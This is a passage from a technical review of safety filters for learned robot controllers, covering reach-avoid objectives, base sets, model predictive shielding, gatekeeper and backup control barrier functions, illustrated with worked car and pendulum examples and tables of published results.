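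The margin-based objective needs no such bound. A policy trained with it keeps 0.40 m of clearance where there is room, and still goes through a gap with 0.05 m to spare if there is no other way to the target. This objective is therefore the better choice when the errors are hard to estimate and the filter can look far enough ahead. Yun and colleagues assume a known model without random disturbances. Under that assumption, the faster policy protects more states if the filter has a short look-ahead.

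## What happens after the target is reached

Both kinds of reach-avoid objective score a run only until it reaches the target, so a fallback policy can get the best possible score and still leave the system in a state from which it is bound to fail.

### A car that arrives too fast

Take the car again, 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with the marked bay between 10 and 20 metres from the wall as its target. Even under full braking, it drives straight through the bay:

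| Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20.0 m/s | 40 m |
| 20 m (enters the bay) | 17.3 m/s | 30 m |
| 10 m (leaves the bay) | 14.1 m/s | 20 m |
| 0 m (hits the wall) | 10.0 m/s | – |

A filter that treats arrival in the bay as proof of safety accepts the first state. It also accepts every state inside the bay, because the car has already arrived. It doesn't reject an action until the car is about to leave the bay. By then, the fallback policy has only 10 metres to stop the car and needs 20.

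Sharpless and colleagues trained a reach-avoid policy in a grid world where the agent constantly drifts upwards. The policy's paths avoided the obstacle on the way to the target, but some ended where a later collision was inevitable.

### Why a base set solves the problem

The problem disappears if the target is a base set. Let B be a control-invariant target without failure states, and let R be its reach-avoid set. R contains B, because a system in B has already arrived. Now take any state s in R:

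- If s is in B, some action keeps the system in B, and therefore in R.
- If s is outside B, some path s, s₁, s₂ and so on ends in B without a failure. The rest of that path, from s₁ onwards, also ends in B without a failure, so s₁ is in R.

In both cases, some action keeps the system in R, so R is control-invariant. R also contains no failure states, because a path that starts in one has already failed. The same argument works with disturbances if we replace "some path" with "some policy that succeeds against every disturbance".

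Only the first case uses the assumption that the target is invariant. The bay does not meet this assumption, because a car in it at 17.3 m/s has no action that keeps it safe indefinitely.

R is larger than B if at least one harmless state outside B has an action that leads into B. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) describe computing R from B as a standard way to compute control-invariant sets, and note that the result is typically larger than the target.

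R can be smaller than the maximal safe set. For example, a robot in a locked room can stay safe forever but can't reach a dock outside. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) cites proofs that this gap can close for controllable systems without disturbances. Under a further condition, the set of states that can reach a control-invariant set within k steps converges exponentially to the maximal control-invariant set as k grows.

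The target can also satisfy a weaker condition. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) studies sets that the system may leave, provided it can return within N steps. The proof still works for such a target if the system can always return without failing, because the first step out then leads to a state from which the system can reach the target safely. This could suit a drone that has to keep circling and passes through the same region on every lap.

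### Splitting the safe set in two

*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds a filter by splitting the maximal safe set under worst-case disturbances into a target set and a reach-avoid set that covers the rest. The target set comes from model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead at every step and requires each plan to end in a known safe region. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that brings the system to the target set from further away.

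The target only has to be a set of states from which a known controller avoids failure forever. The system may leave the target along the way, so the target doesn't have to be control-invariant. For example, a car that enters the bay at 12 m/s needs 14.4 metres to stop. It leaves the bay but stops 5.6 metres short of the wall, so its state on entering the bay can belong to the target.

To compute the reach-avoid set, the 2023 paper uses the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues, with a maximum over disturbances added. It solves the equation by policy iteration, which alternates between two steps:

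1. Evaluate the current policy by finding its value V in every state, with the disturbance doing its worst.
2. Improve the policy by choosing, in every state, the action that gives the lowest right-hand side of the equation when V is the value of the next state.

Li and colleagues prove that the values never rise from one round to the next. The new policy minimises the right-hand side, so applying its update once to the old policy's value, V₀, gives a result no higher than V₀. The update preserves order, so a lower input can't give a higher output. Repeating it therefore never raises the values, and they converge to the value of the new policy. Since the update is also a contraction, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

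The filter's set of accepted states therefore never shrinks between rounds. The designer could also stop early, because with exact values the current policy can bring the system to the target from every state accepted so far.

Exact policy iteration needs a separate calculation for every state, so it works only for small systems. For larger ones, Li and colleagues train three networks together. One chooses the control, another chooses a disturbance meant to make the first fail, and a critic estimates the value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a negative value from the trained critic no longer guarantees a safe arrival.

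### How to make a base set

For many robots, the base set consists of states at rest. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that slowing down often leads to a known safe set. But the set of rest states may have no volume. For the car, it is the line v = 0, and the slightest push moves the car off it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* therefore recommends showing that a controller returns the system to such a set, or finding a larger invariant region around it.

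A common way to find that region is to design a linear controller around an equilibrium, a state in which the system can remain at rest. The pendulum on which Li and colleagues tested their filter makes a convenient example. Let x₁ be its angle from upright in radians and x₂ its angular velocity. Without disturbances, its angular acceleration is

15 sin x₁ + 3u,

where the motor torque u must stay between −5 and 5. The angle must stay within 60 degrees of upright and the speed within 2 radians per second.

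Near the upright position sin x₁ is almost x₁, so the acceleration is about 15x₁ + 3u. The controller u = −8x₁ − 2x₂ turns this into −9x₁ − 6x₂, which pulls the pendulum back and damps its motion. (Li and colleagues use a linear quadratic regulator, which chooses the two gains by weighing deviations from upright against motor effort.)

The next step is to find a function that measures how far the pendulum is from rest and always decreases under this controller. One such function is

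E = 21x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂².

In the linear model, E falls at a rate of 36x₁² + 8x₂², which is positive except when x₁ and x₂ are both zero. The states with E ≤ c form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Since E cannot rise, the pendulum cannot leave the ellipse.

This argument holds only while the motor can deliver the torque that the controller demands, so c has an upper limit. In general, if the controller is u = −Kx and E = xᵀPx, the largest torque it demands on the ellipse is the square root of c·KP⁻¹Kᵀ. Similar formulas give the largest speed and angle:

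| Limit | Largest value on the ellipse | Highest c allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Torque of 5 | 2.22√c | 5.06 |
| Speed of 2 radians per second | 1.11√c | 3.24 |
| Angle of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) | 0.24√c | 18.6 |

The speed limit is the tightest, so c = 3.2 is suitable. The ellipse then extends to about 25 degrees and just under 2 radians per second, and the controller never commands a torque above 4.

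The real pendulum isn't linear, but replacing x₁ by sin x₁ doesn't make E rise anywhere on this ellipse. The disturbances in the 2023 paper are also too weak to push the pendulum out, because they can raise E at a rate of at most 0.35, while the controller lowers it at a rate of at least 4 on the border.

Li and colleagues use a small box as the target, with angles up to 15 degrees and speeds up to 0.5 radians per second. The box isn't invariant, because a pendulum at 15 degrees that is still moving outwards leaves it at once. But the whole box lies inside the ellipse, so the pendulum can safely start from any state in it. Even if it starts at one of the worst corners, where E is 2.21, it never swings past 21 degrees.

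A small base set is enough if the policy can reach it from far away and the filter can simulate the whole trajectory. With a short look-ahead, a larger base set lets the filter accept more states. One option is to build the set from many equilibria. This pendulum's motor can hold it still at any angle up to 60 degrees, so the base set could include slow motion around each of those positions. Fontanari and colleagues describe an earlier method, Viability Boundary Optimal Control, whose target consists of a robot's equilibria. It trains a network on states along the border of the reach-avoid set, which takes less data than the Hamilton-Jacobi approach. However, it ignores disturbances and requires a robot that can drive each of its joints directly.

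*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) describes a filter that enlarges the base set while the system is running. The filter stores small balls of certified states and adds them to the original set, so later simulations only have to reach one of the balls. The set can grow this way because, as the proof above shows, a state that can safely reach the base set is itself safe to aim for.

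### Alternatives to a base set

Other objectives have different requirements for what happens after arrival, or have no target. The table compares them for a car with no reverse gear that is driving towards the wall from 20 metres away.

| Objective | What counts as success | Highest speed accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid-only | Never failing | 14.1 m/s |
| Reach-avoid, with the bay as target | Reaching the bay before any failure | No limit |
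| Reach-avoid, with a stop short of the wall as target | Stopping before any failure | 14.1 m/s |
| Reach-avoid-stay, with the bay as target | Reaching the bay, remaining there and never failing | 10 m/s |
| Reach-always-avoid, with the bay as target | Reaching the bay at some time and never failing | 14.1 m/s |

### Avoid-only training

An avoid-only objective needs no target. It scores a path by its largest failure margin g, as in the original Hamilton-Jacobi formulation. Its exact solution gives the maximal safe set, including the state of the robot in the locked room.

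The drawback is that the policy isn't rewarded for entering any particular safe set. Suppose a car without a target starts 5 metres from the wall and drives away. Its score can't get better than −5, and it gets that score however it drives, provided it stays at least 5 metres from the wall, so it may stop or drive back and forth for ever.

A filter that checks its fallback policy by simulation has to end the simulation at some point. If it ends 20 metres from the wall with the car approaching at 12 m/s, the car can still stop. At 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 metres and will crash. Neither simulation contains a collision, so the filter needs other evidence that the last state is safe. It could use the avoid-only critic, but then the guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. A base set removes this dependence because a known controller takes over when the simulation ends.

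*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* shows that avoiding failure for a fixed time is a kind of reach-avoid problem. The target is the set of all permitted states, and the system must be in it at the end of that time. This set is usually not control-invariant, so a system that succeeds may still be unable to avoid failure afterward.

Fontanari and colleagues point out that if every step carries some risk, the probability of eventually failing may be 1 from most states, and an avoid-only critic then can't distinguish good states from bad ones. If the run instead ends on reaching a target, the probability of success stays informative, but it leaves out any risk after arrival. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, for example, one could still blow a drone out of its base set, so lasting safety would still need a separate argument.

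Avoid-only filters can still be useful where a base set is hard to define. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to turn and shift objects between its fingers, and added a filter whose only purpose is to prevent drops. A base set would be hard to define for this task because what counts as a secure grip depends on the object, the grasp and the direction of gravity. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object's position, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. These are good results for a real robot, but the filter does not guarantee safety.

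### Reach-avoid-stay

Sometimes the designer knows where the system should end up but not which speeds allow it to stay there. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024) use the learning program to find those speeds.

One method first looks for the stay set, the states from which some control can keep the system in the target and clear of failure for ever. With signs converted, it combines the two margins into m = max{l, g} and scores a path by the supremum of γᵗm(sₜ) over all times t. The score is positive if the system ever leaves the target or fails. Otherwise, every term is negative but approaches zero as t grows, so the score is zero.

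The second step trains a reach-avoid policy with the stay set as its target. The score from the first step can't serve as the target margin, because it is zero throughout the stay set, and a system that never arrives would also get a value of zero. Chenevert and colleagues therefore replace the score inside the stay set with the original margin l, which is negative there. The system follows the reach-avoid policy until it enters the stay set, then switches to the policy from the first step.

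They prove that, without training errors, this finds every state from which the task is possible. A system that stays in the target forever must be in the stay set from some point on, so it must have reached that set safely. Conversely, a system that reaches the stay set can switch policies and remain there. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) examines a related two-step construction and finds a small discrepancy at the border of the target. States outside the stay set whose reach-avoid value is exactly zero may not satisfy a strict version of the task.

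The experiments used an air taxi with 18 state variables, which has to avoid a building and two other aircraft, and a tractor with five, which has to pull alongside a moving combine harvester. Chenevert and colleagues compared their method with the reach-avoid objective from 2022 that discounts the margins:

| | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid policy reaches the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
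| Reach-avoid policy reaches it and stays | 0% | 73.5% |
| Reach-avoid-stay policy reaches it and stays | 93.0% | 99.3% |

In one run, the reach-avoid policy began to slow the tractor only in the middle of the target, while the other policy would have braked before entering it. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its own critic had accepted all 1,000 start states, but that can hardly explain a drop from 98.9% to 0%.

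Chenevert and colleagues also report that the learned set was 95.8% accurate for the taxi and 99.4% for the tractor. They measured this with their own trained policy and disturbance, and counted a rejection as correct if that policy failed from the rejected state, even though a better policy might have succeeded. The figures therefore measure how well the critic predicts its own policy more than how close the learned set is to the largest possible one. Chenevert and colleagues also warn that errors in the stay set grow in the second step.

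A safety filter doesn't require the system to stay in the target. The car that enters the bay at 12 m/s and stops 5.6 metres from the wall is safe, but it can't complete the task because it has no reverse gear. The method is most useful to a filter for finding a base set inside a target that is too large or too loosely defined.

### Reach-always-avoid

The reach-always-avoid objective of Sharpless and colleagues accepts this car. The system has to reach the target at some time and must never fail, before or after, but it may leave the target again. With signs converted, a path scores

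max{ min over t of l(sₜ), max over t of g(sₜ) },

where both t's run over the whole future.

Sharpless and colleagues prove that this problem splits into two familiar ones. Solving an avoid-only problem gives V_A(s), the lowest worst-case g achievable from s. A reach-avoid problem then uses max{l(s), V_A(s)} as its target margin in place of l(s). When the car enters the bay at 17.3 m/s, l is 0 but V_A is +10, because the car would overshoot the wall by 10 metres. The new margin is +10, so the state no longer counts as an arrival.

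The new target is therefore the part of the old one that lies in the maximal safe set. Li and colleagues put the same condition on their target but start from a known controller, whereas here both V_A and the policy that avoids failure after arrival are learned. A simulation can confirm that the system reaches the target, but a filter would need further evidence that the system stays safe afterwards, as it would with avoid-only training.

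The policy also needs some memory. Suppose a robot can reach its target only by crossing a minor hazard. It should cross if it hasn't yet reached the target and stay away afterward, so its position alone doesn't determine what it should do. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state, the best l and the worst g so far, and prove that additional memory can't improve the result.

The DOHJ-PPO algorithm learns the two problems at the same time. Practice runs for the avoid-only part start from states that the full policy has visited. Otherwise, that part might learn to stay safe in a region far from the target, where the full policy never uses it.

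Sharpless and colleagues report that DOHJ-PPO had high success rates and generally needed the fewest steps in the earlier comparison with ten other methods. Some of those methods were based on temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. DOHJ-PPO's lead under moderate noise is less certain than its other results, because the researchers plotted only the best of three training runs for each method. The theory assumes that actions have predictable results. For random dynamics, the algorithm relies on an approximation that swaps the order of taking averages and taking maxima or minima, and Sharpless and colleagues say that guarantees for this case need more work.

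## Building a safety filter from a trained fallback policy

A filter with a trained fallback policy and a base set still needs a way to decide, many times a second, whether the fallback would succeed from the state the next action leads to. Training also produces a critic, whose value is supposed to predict this. Evaluating the critic takes almost no compute, but its predictions are wrong too often.

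### How often a learned value is wrong

Hsu and colleagues checked their critics by simulating the trained policy from many states and comparing the outcomes with the critics' predictions. In two of the test systems, a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer must reach a small circle without leaving a larger one around it. The attack-defence game is the pursuit game between two such cars.

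| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attack-defence game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The exact solution of the discounted equation never gives a false success. But the trained critics had a higher rate of false successes than of false failures on every system, and their false-success rate was much higher with six state variables than with three.

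For a filter, even the 6.6% may be optimistic. The tests covered the whole state space, but a filter depends most on the critic near the border of the protected set, where the decision changes from accept to reject. A main controller that benefits from driving fast or close to obstacles will spend a lot of time there. One wrong acceptance can put the system in a state from which the fallback fails.

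A stricter threshold, such as accepting only values below −0.1, removes some false successes. But nobody knows in advance how large the critic's errors are, so choosing the threshold requires separate statistical tests.

### The simulation check

Hsu and colleagues propose to treat the trained policy as an "untrusted oracle". The filter uses its actions but ignores its critic's opinion of them, and finds out by simulation whether they work:

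1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates that action for one control step.
3. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for up to T seconds.
4. If the simulated run reaches the base set without a failure, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it runs the fallback policy.

Suppose the car from the earlier examples is driving toward the wall at 20 m/s, and the main controller keeps proposing to hold that speed for another half second. The fallback policy is full braking, which needs 40 metres to stop the car.

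| Distance now | Distance after the proposed action | Result of braking from there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 m | 52 m | Stops 12 m from the wall | Accept |
| 52 m | 42 m | Stops 2 m from the wall | Accept |
| 42 m | 32 m | Hits the wall | Reject and brake |

Half a second before it rejects the action at 42 metres, the filter simulates braking from that point and confirms that it works.

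With an exact simulator, the false-success rate is zero by construction. Every acceptance rests on a complete successful run, and the real system would repeat that run step for step. (The fallback policy has to be deterministic for this. A policy that chooses its actions at random during training must stop doing so in the filter.)

A poorly trained policy only shrinks the protected set, because its failures show up in the simulation. In the worst case, the policy never reaches the base set from outside, so the filter confines the system to the base set, where it is safe but probably can't do anything useful.

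The loss was small for the two steering cars. In simulation, the trained policies failed from 4.8% and 2.5% of the states where success was possible. Those states were presumably identified from the exact reach-avoid set, which Hsu and colleagues had derived geometrically.

This target is unsuitable for a filter that has to keep the car safe forever. The car with the higher turning rate has a minimum turning radius of 0.6, and the outer circle has a radius of 1. If that car starts at the centre of the target, its tightest turn takes it 1.2 from the centre, which is outside the outer circle, and no other steering keeps it closer. The check therefore guarantees that the car reaches the target safely, but some arrivals lead to a later failure.

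### When the simulator is wrong

If a wet road reduces braking from 5 to 4.5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 metres to stop. The filter in the table still accepts the action at 52 metres because its simulation models the policy correctly but assumes braking of 5 m/s². The car later hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

The simplest remedy is to simulate the weaker brakes. The filter then rejects the action at 52 metres, and the car stops 7.6 metres from the wall on a wet road and 12 metres from it on a dry one. This works because the worst case is obvious. With many uncertain quantities, the worst combination may be unclear, and a set of separate simulations can miss it.

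Small errors also weaken the argument that a fallback verified at one step will still work at the next, because the system arrives in a slightly different state from the predicted one that the filter checked. Hsu and colleagues expect simulation to give far fewer false successes than the critic, even when the simulator is slightly inaccurate. They did not measure this, but it seems plausible because a simulation usually contains only the model's errors, not those of a network trained on it.

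They measured what happens when the simulation makes a wrong assumption about another agent. In the attack-defence game, the check simulates the attacker against the defender's learned policy. They took a sample of states from which the attacker had won in simulation and replaced the learned defender with an exhaustive search. The search divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and tried all 59,049 ways of choosing one of three steering actions for each interval, with a second round if the worst run was still undecided. In 33% of these states, some sequence beat the attacker. The learned defender chased the attacker straight away, while a better defender sometimes blocked the attacker's path to the target.

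The cars moved exactly as the simulator predicted, so all of the 33% came from simulating an opponent that was too weak. A safety filter for a car in traffic has the same problem with simulating every other driver.

### Model predictive shielding

The simulation check with a plain switch to the fallback is called model predictive shielding. Bastani introduced it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) and proved that a system starting in any permitted initial state stays safe whatever the main controller does.

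*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) builds the fallback from a recovery policy, which brings the system to an equilibrium, and a stabilising policy, which holds it there. For a robot that can brake, the recovery policy applies the brakes. Yun and colleagues make the same division, using a learned policy outside the base set and a linear controller inside it. Only the linear controller and its base set need a proof, because the simulation checks the learned policy, however it was trained.

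A fallback policy trained to reach a base set doesn't account for the main task, so a delivery robot may turn round and head for its dock each time the shield overrides the main policy. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the fallback's action in these cases with one from a short-range planner. The planner searches for a useful sequence of actions that passes only through states from which the fallback would succeed, and it uses the main policy's estimates of long-term reward to choose where the sequence should end. With this planner, the robot rarely has to follow the fallback.

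### Switching later: gatekeeper

Model predictive shielding allows an action only if the fallback policy would work after one more control step. It can therefore reject a harmless action when the fallback would fail at that point but work a few seconds later. Suppose a car is driving in an empty lane with another vehicle in the lane beside it, and the fallback policy is to move two lanes over. Changing lanes now would cause a collision, so the shield rejects driving straight on.

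The gatekeeper filter also simulates later switches. Each simulation runs the main controller for T_S seconds and then the fallback policy. The filter searches for the largest T_S, up to a limit, for which the whole run is safe and ends in the base set. If it finds one above zero, the main controller keeps running. Model predictive shielding is the special case that tries only a T_S of one control step, so gatekeeper accepts every state that the shield accepts.

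The guarantee carries over from step to step because the old plan stays available. Suppose the filter has verified a plan that runs the main controller for three seconds and then switches to the fallback. One step later, the rest of that plan is still valid, so the search will find a plan at least as long as that remainder.

Gatekeeper requires a main controller that the filter can simulate, whereas model predictive shielding requires only the proposed action and so works with a human driver. In the lane example, gatekeeper relies on the main controller to drive straight for several seconds, during which the fallback would fail if it took over. If a human driver does something else in that time, the verified plan no longer applies.

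### Backup control barrier functions

Both methods above switch between two policies. A backup control barrier function instead makes the smallest correction to the proposed action that keeps the fallback usable, and introduces the correction gradually as the system approaches the limit.

It starts from the fallback policy's recoverable set over a horizon of T seconds. Let x_τ be the state that the fallback reaches τ seconds after starting from x. Then x belongs to the set if

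W(x) = max{ max over τ from 0 to T of g(x_τ), l(x_T) }

is zero or below. This is the reach-avoid score for one fixed policy and one fixed stopping time. Kim and colleagues use the opposite signs, so in their version it is a minimum over the rollout: the smallest clearance along the way, or the depth in the base set at the end if that is smaller. They call such a barrier implicit because no formula for it exists. The filter gets its value at the current state by running the simulation.

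The set is control-invariant because following the fallback keeps the system in it. To let the main controller act, the filter needs an estimate of how a different action would change the rollout. It therefore computes, along with the rollout, a sensitivity matrix S_τ that describes how a small change in the current state changes the state τ seconds later.

Suppose the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force or a torque usually does, so that the state changes at the rate p(x) + M(x)u. If π(x) is the fallback's action, the constraint for each point of the rollout is

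∇g(x_τ)ᵀ S_τ M(x) (u − π(x)) ≤ −α g(x_τ).

The left side is the rate at which the action u raises the failure margin at that point, compared with the fallback's action. The right side is the clearance there times a positive constant α that the designer chooses. The published version allows a more general function of the clearance. A similar constraint keeps the end of the rollout in the base set.

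Everything in this inequality except u comes from the current state and the simulated fallback, so the constraint is linear in u. The filter can then find the permitted action closest to the proposed one by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves in milliseconds. When the state is inside the set, a solution always exists, because setting u = π(x) makes the left side zero and the right side is never negative.

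For the car, the tightest constraint comes from the point where full braking would bring it to rest. At speed v that happens after v/5 seconds, and a car that accelerates at u instead of −5 m/s² uses up the remaining distance at a rate of (u + 5) · v/5. At 20 m/s the constraint is 4(u + 5) ≤ α(d − 40). With α = 1 per second it gives:

| Distance to the wall | Distance left after full braking | Highest acceleration allowed |
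|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | 3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 52 m | 12 m | −2 m/s² |
| 42 m | 2 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

The shield from the earlier table lets the car hold its speed at 52 metres and then brakes as hard as it can at 42. The barrier function starts to brake gently below 60 metres, which is more comfortable but interferes sooner. A larger α makes the barrier function behave more like the shield.

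The method places stricter requirements on a trained fallback policy than a simulation check does. The sensitivities depend on how the policy's action changes from state to state, and the theory assumes that the action never jumps. In policies that reach a target in the shortest possible time, the action often jumps, for example from full throttle to full braking. A neural network trained to arrive early smooths such a jump into a steep slope, which can make the sensitivities very large.

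Real filters also enforce the constraint only at a finite number of points on the rollout. If the points are 0.1 seconds apart, a car at 20 m/s travels two metres between them, so the rollout can pass through a thin obstacle without any of the points landing on it unless the designer adds a margin. Yun and colleagues build their filter this way, and their guarantee covers the time between control steps only if the control rate is fast enough.

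### The three designs with the same fallback policy

In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues gave all three filters the same hand-designed fallback policy and compared how often each left the main controller's action unchanged. In one scenario, a robot must pass through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot can hide in a pocket at the side. The other scenario is the highway with the occupied neighbouring lane. The figures are averages over five runs with different starts.

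| | Backup control barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: action unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Hallway: computing time per step | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms |
| Highway: action unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: computing time per step | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms |

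Simulating gatekeeper's candidate switching times in parallel reduced the computation time to 1.30 ms in the hallway and 2.97 ms on the highway, about the same as for model predictive shielding.

The first row somewhat overstates the barrier function's interference, because a tiny correction counts as much as a complete takeover. The failure to reach the goal is harder to attribute to the way interventions are counted. In the hallway, the fallback policy returns to the pocket unless the robot is already at the goal. With the barrier function or the shield, the robot keeps retreating to the pocket whenever the obstacle approaches. With gatekeeper, it waits for the obstacle to pass once, then leaves when the simulation shows that it can continue to the goal.

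But the goal region is part of the base set here, and a better fallback policy would head for it when the pocket is too far away. Gatekeeper's advantage therefore comes at least partly from the weakness of this fallback. A perfect fallback, one that succeeds from every state in the reach-avoid set, would remove the advantage altogether, provided model predictive shielding looks far enough ahead. Suppose gatekeeper has found a safe run that follows the main controller for a while and then the fallback. The state after the first step is in the reach-avoid set, because the rest of the run reaches the base set safely. The perfect fallback would therefore succeed from that state, and model predictive shielding would accept the same action.

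Better training and a search over switching times can thus both make up for the same loss. Kim and colleagues warn that gatekeeper behaves almost like the shield if its search horizon is short or its grid of switching times is coarse. If the trained policy falls slightly short of the ideal, the search may still be worth the modest extra computation.

### Filtering with the reach-avoid value

If the reach-avoid value is exact, the filter needs no rollouts. Controllers usually follow the control that lowers this value fastest, which takes the system to the target in minimum time. Begzadić and colleagues use the value only to limit the main controller, which may apply any control that still lets the system get back to the target safely before a deadline.

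The protected set then changes with time. For example, a robot drives along a line at up to 1 m/s, and its charging area covers all positions below zero. At position x with τ seconds left, the value is V = x − τ, so the robot can be up to 60 metres away with a minute left, but only 10 metres away with ten seconds left.

The filter limits how fast V may rise to α times the distance that V still has to zero. As the clock alone raises V by 1 per second, the robot's velocity away from the charger can be at most α(τ − x) − 1. With α = 0.1 per second and the robot 20 metres out:

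| Time left | Highest velocity away from the charger |
|---|---|
| 60 s | No restriction |
| 25 s | −0.5 m/s |
| 20 s | −1 m/s |

With a minute left, the robot can keep exploring. At 25 seconds it must return at half speed or faster, and at 20 seconds it must return at full speed. A policy that followed the minimum-time control would have turned back immediately.

The value function has kinks, where the gradient used in the constraint doesn't exist. Begzadić and colleagues define a weaker barrier function that can have kinks, and prove that the reach-avoid value function qualifies, even with worst-case disturbances. At almost every state and time in the protected set, some control satisfies the constraint. They assume that the system can stay in the target once it arrives, so reaching the target early is as good as being there at the deadline.

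One test of the filter used a cart that learns to swing up a pole. The cart must not go too far to either side, and a forbidden range of angles means the pole can swing up in only one direction. Each 15-second run has to end with the cart near its starting place and the pole hanging almost still. The value was computed numerically for the four state variables, and a standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, controlled the cart through the filter.

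| Filter during training | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 99.437% |
| Avoid-only value | 0.563% |
| Reach-avoid value | 0.070% |
| Reach-avoid value, each run starting where the last one ended | 0.000% |

The two kinds of filter prevented failures about equally well. Runs with the reach-avoid filter ended near the target, while runs with the avoid-only filter ended all over the state space, so only the reach-avoid filter allowed training to continue without someone putting the cart back. The rewards over the first ten seconds were close to those without a filter.

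Relying on the exact value also limits the filter. For systems with many more variables, a neural network would have to estimate the value, and it could produce the same false successes as any other critic. Begzadić and colleagues mention learned values as future work.

### Agile But Safe: a learned value on a fast robot

Some robots can't simulate their future well enough to use a rollout. The four-legged robot in *Agile But Safe* (2024) runs at up to 3.1 m/s between obstacles that it sees through a single camera. A network converts the image to distances along 11 rays, and the robot has no map in which to simulate a manoeuvre. Its filter uses a learned reach-avoid value instead of a rollout.

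The main controller is trained on a goal-reaching objective that combines large rewards for being at the goal when time runs out, a bonus for speed and a penalty of 100 for collisions. This agile policy avoids most obstacles on its own, but not nearly all. The researchers then ran it for 200,000 simulated episodes and trained a value network on the results. They used the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues, but replaced the best next action with the action the agile policy would choose, so the value predicts whether this particular policy will reach the goal without a collision. This change also removes the minimum over noisy estimates that makes other critics too optimistic.

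When the predicted value rises to −0.05 or above, a recovery policy takes over. It can follow any command for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The filter considers only commands for which the value network predicts success, and searches for the one that brings the robot closest to the goal. This search takes at most five steps of gradient descent. The agile policy resumes once the value is low enough again.

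The other filters pass an action if the fallback would succeed afterwards, whereas this one predicts whether the main controller, the agile policy, will succeed. A prediction that the agile policy will fail doesn't establish that the recovery policy can still prevent the collision. The argument that each safe step leaves a safe next step available therefore doesn't apply, and the case for this system rests on its test results.

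In simulation, the researchers placed eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre area, which was more crowded than most of the training maps. They compared the filtered robot with the agile policy alone and with a policy from constrained reinforcement learning. They trained each three times and tested each result on 10,000 runs.

| | Agile policy alone | With the filter | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
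| Reached the goal | 77.3% | 79.1% | 77.4% |
| Collided | 21.7% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Ran out of time | 1.0% | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Average speed when successful | 2.39 m/s | 2.08 m/s | 1.41 m/s |

The filter prevented about three quarters of the collisions with a modest loss of speed. This is a good tradeoff for a safety filter, even though most of the runs it saved timed out before reaching the goal, often because the robot got stuck among dense obstacles.

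Changing the threshold had little effect on the collision rate, which stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1. The remaining collisions probably come from states that the network rated as clearly safe, or from situations in which the recovery policy took over too late. If they came from states rated as barely safe, a stricter threshold should have prevented more of them.

The form of the failure margin mattered much more. Originally, the margin was +1 in a collision and −1 otherwise. The researchers softened this jump by relabelling the last ten steps before each collision with values that rise evenly from −0.8 to 1. Without this change, the collision rate was 14.7% instead of 5.7%, and the value network missed collisions with the sides of obstacles. This supports the suspicion that abrupt changes at an obstacle's edge are hard for a critic to learn. That would also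 be a concern for the safe-arrival objective, but this result doesn't test it directly because the safe-arrival value obeys a different equation.

On the real robot, the filtered system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. It collided once in a dim corridor because the vision network failed to detect an object. The value network had also learned only from stationary obstacles, and *Agile But Safe* warns that an obstacle may still hit the robot if it moves faster than the robot can under the recovery policy.

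## How large the protected set becomes, and what the task gains

The main controller has to do its whole job inside the set of states that the filter protects, so a safe filter is still of little use if that set is too small. The base set, the look-ahead horizon, the fallback policy and the limits on the control inputs determine the set's size.

### What sets the size

Suppose the car's filter checks three seconds ahead, and the base set contains the states where the car is stopped short of the wall. The car takes four seconds to stop from 20 m/s under full braking, so the filter rejects every state at that speed, even a kilometre from the wall. The highest speed it accepts is 15 m/s. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

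| Setup | Highest speed accepted | Distance needed at 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 15 m/s | 5.6 m |
| Horizon of 4 seconds instead of 3 | 20 m/s | 5.6 m |
| Base set includes speeds up to 5 m/s, with room to stop | 20 m/s | 5.6 m |
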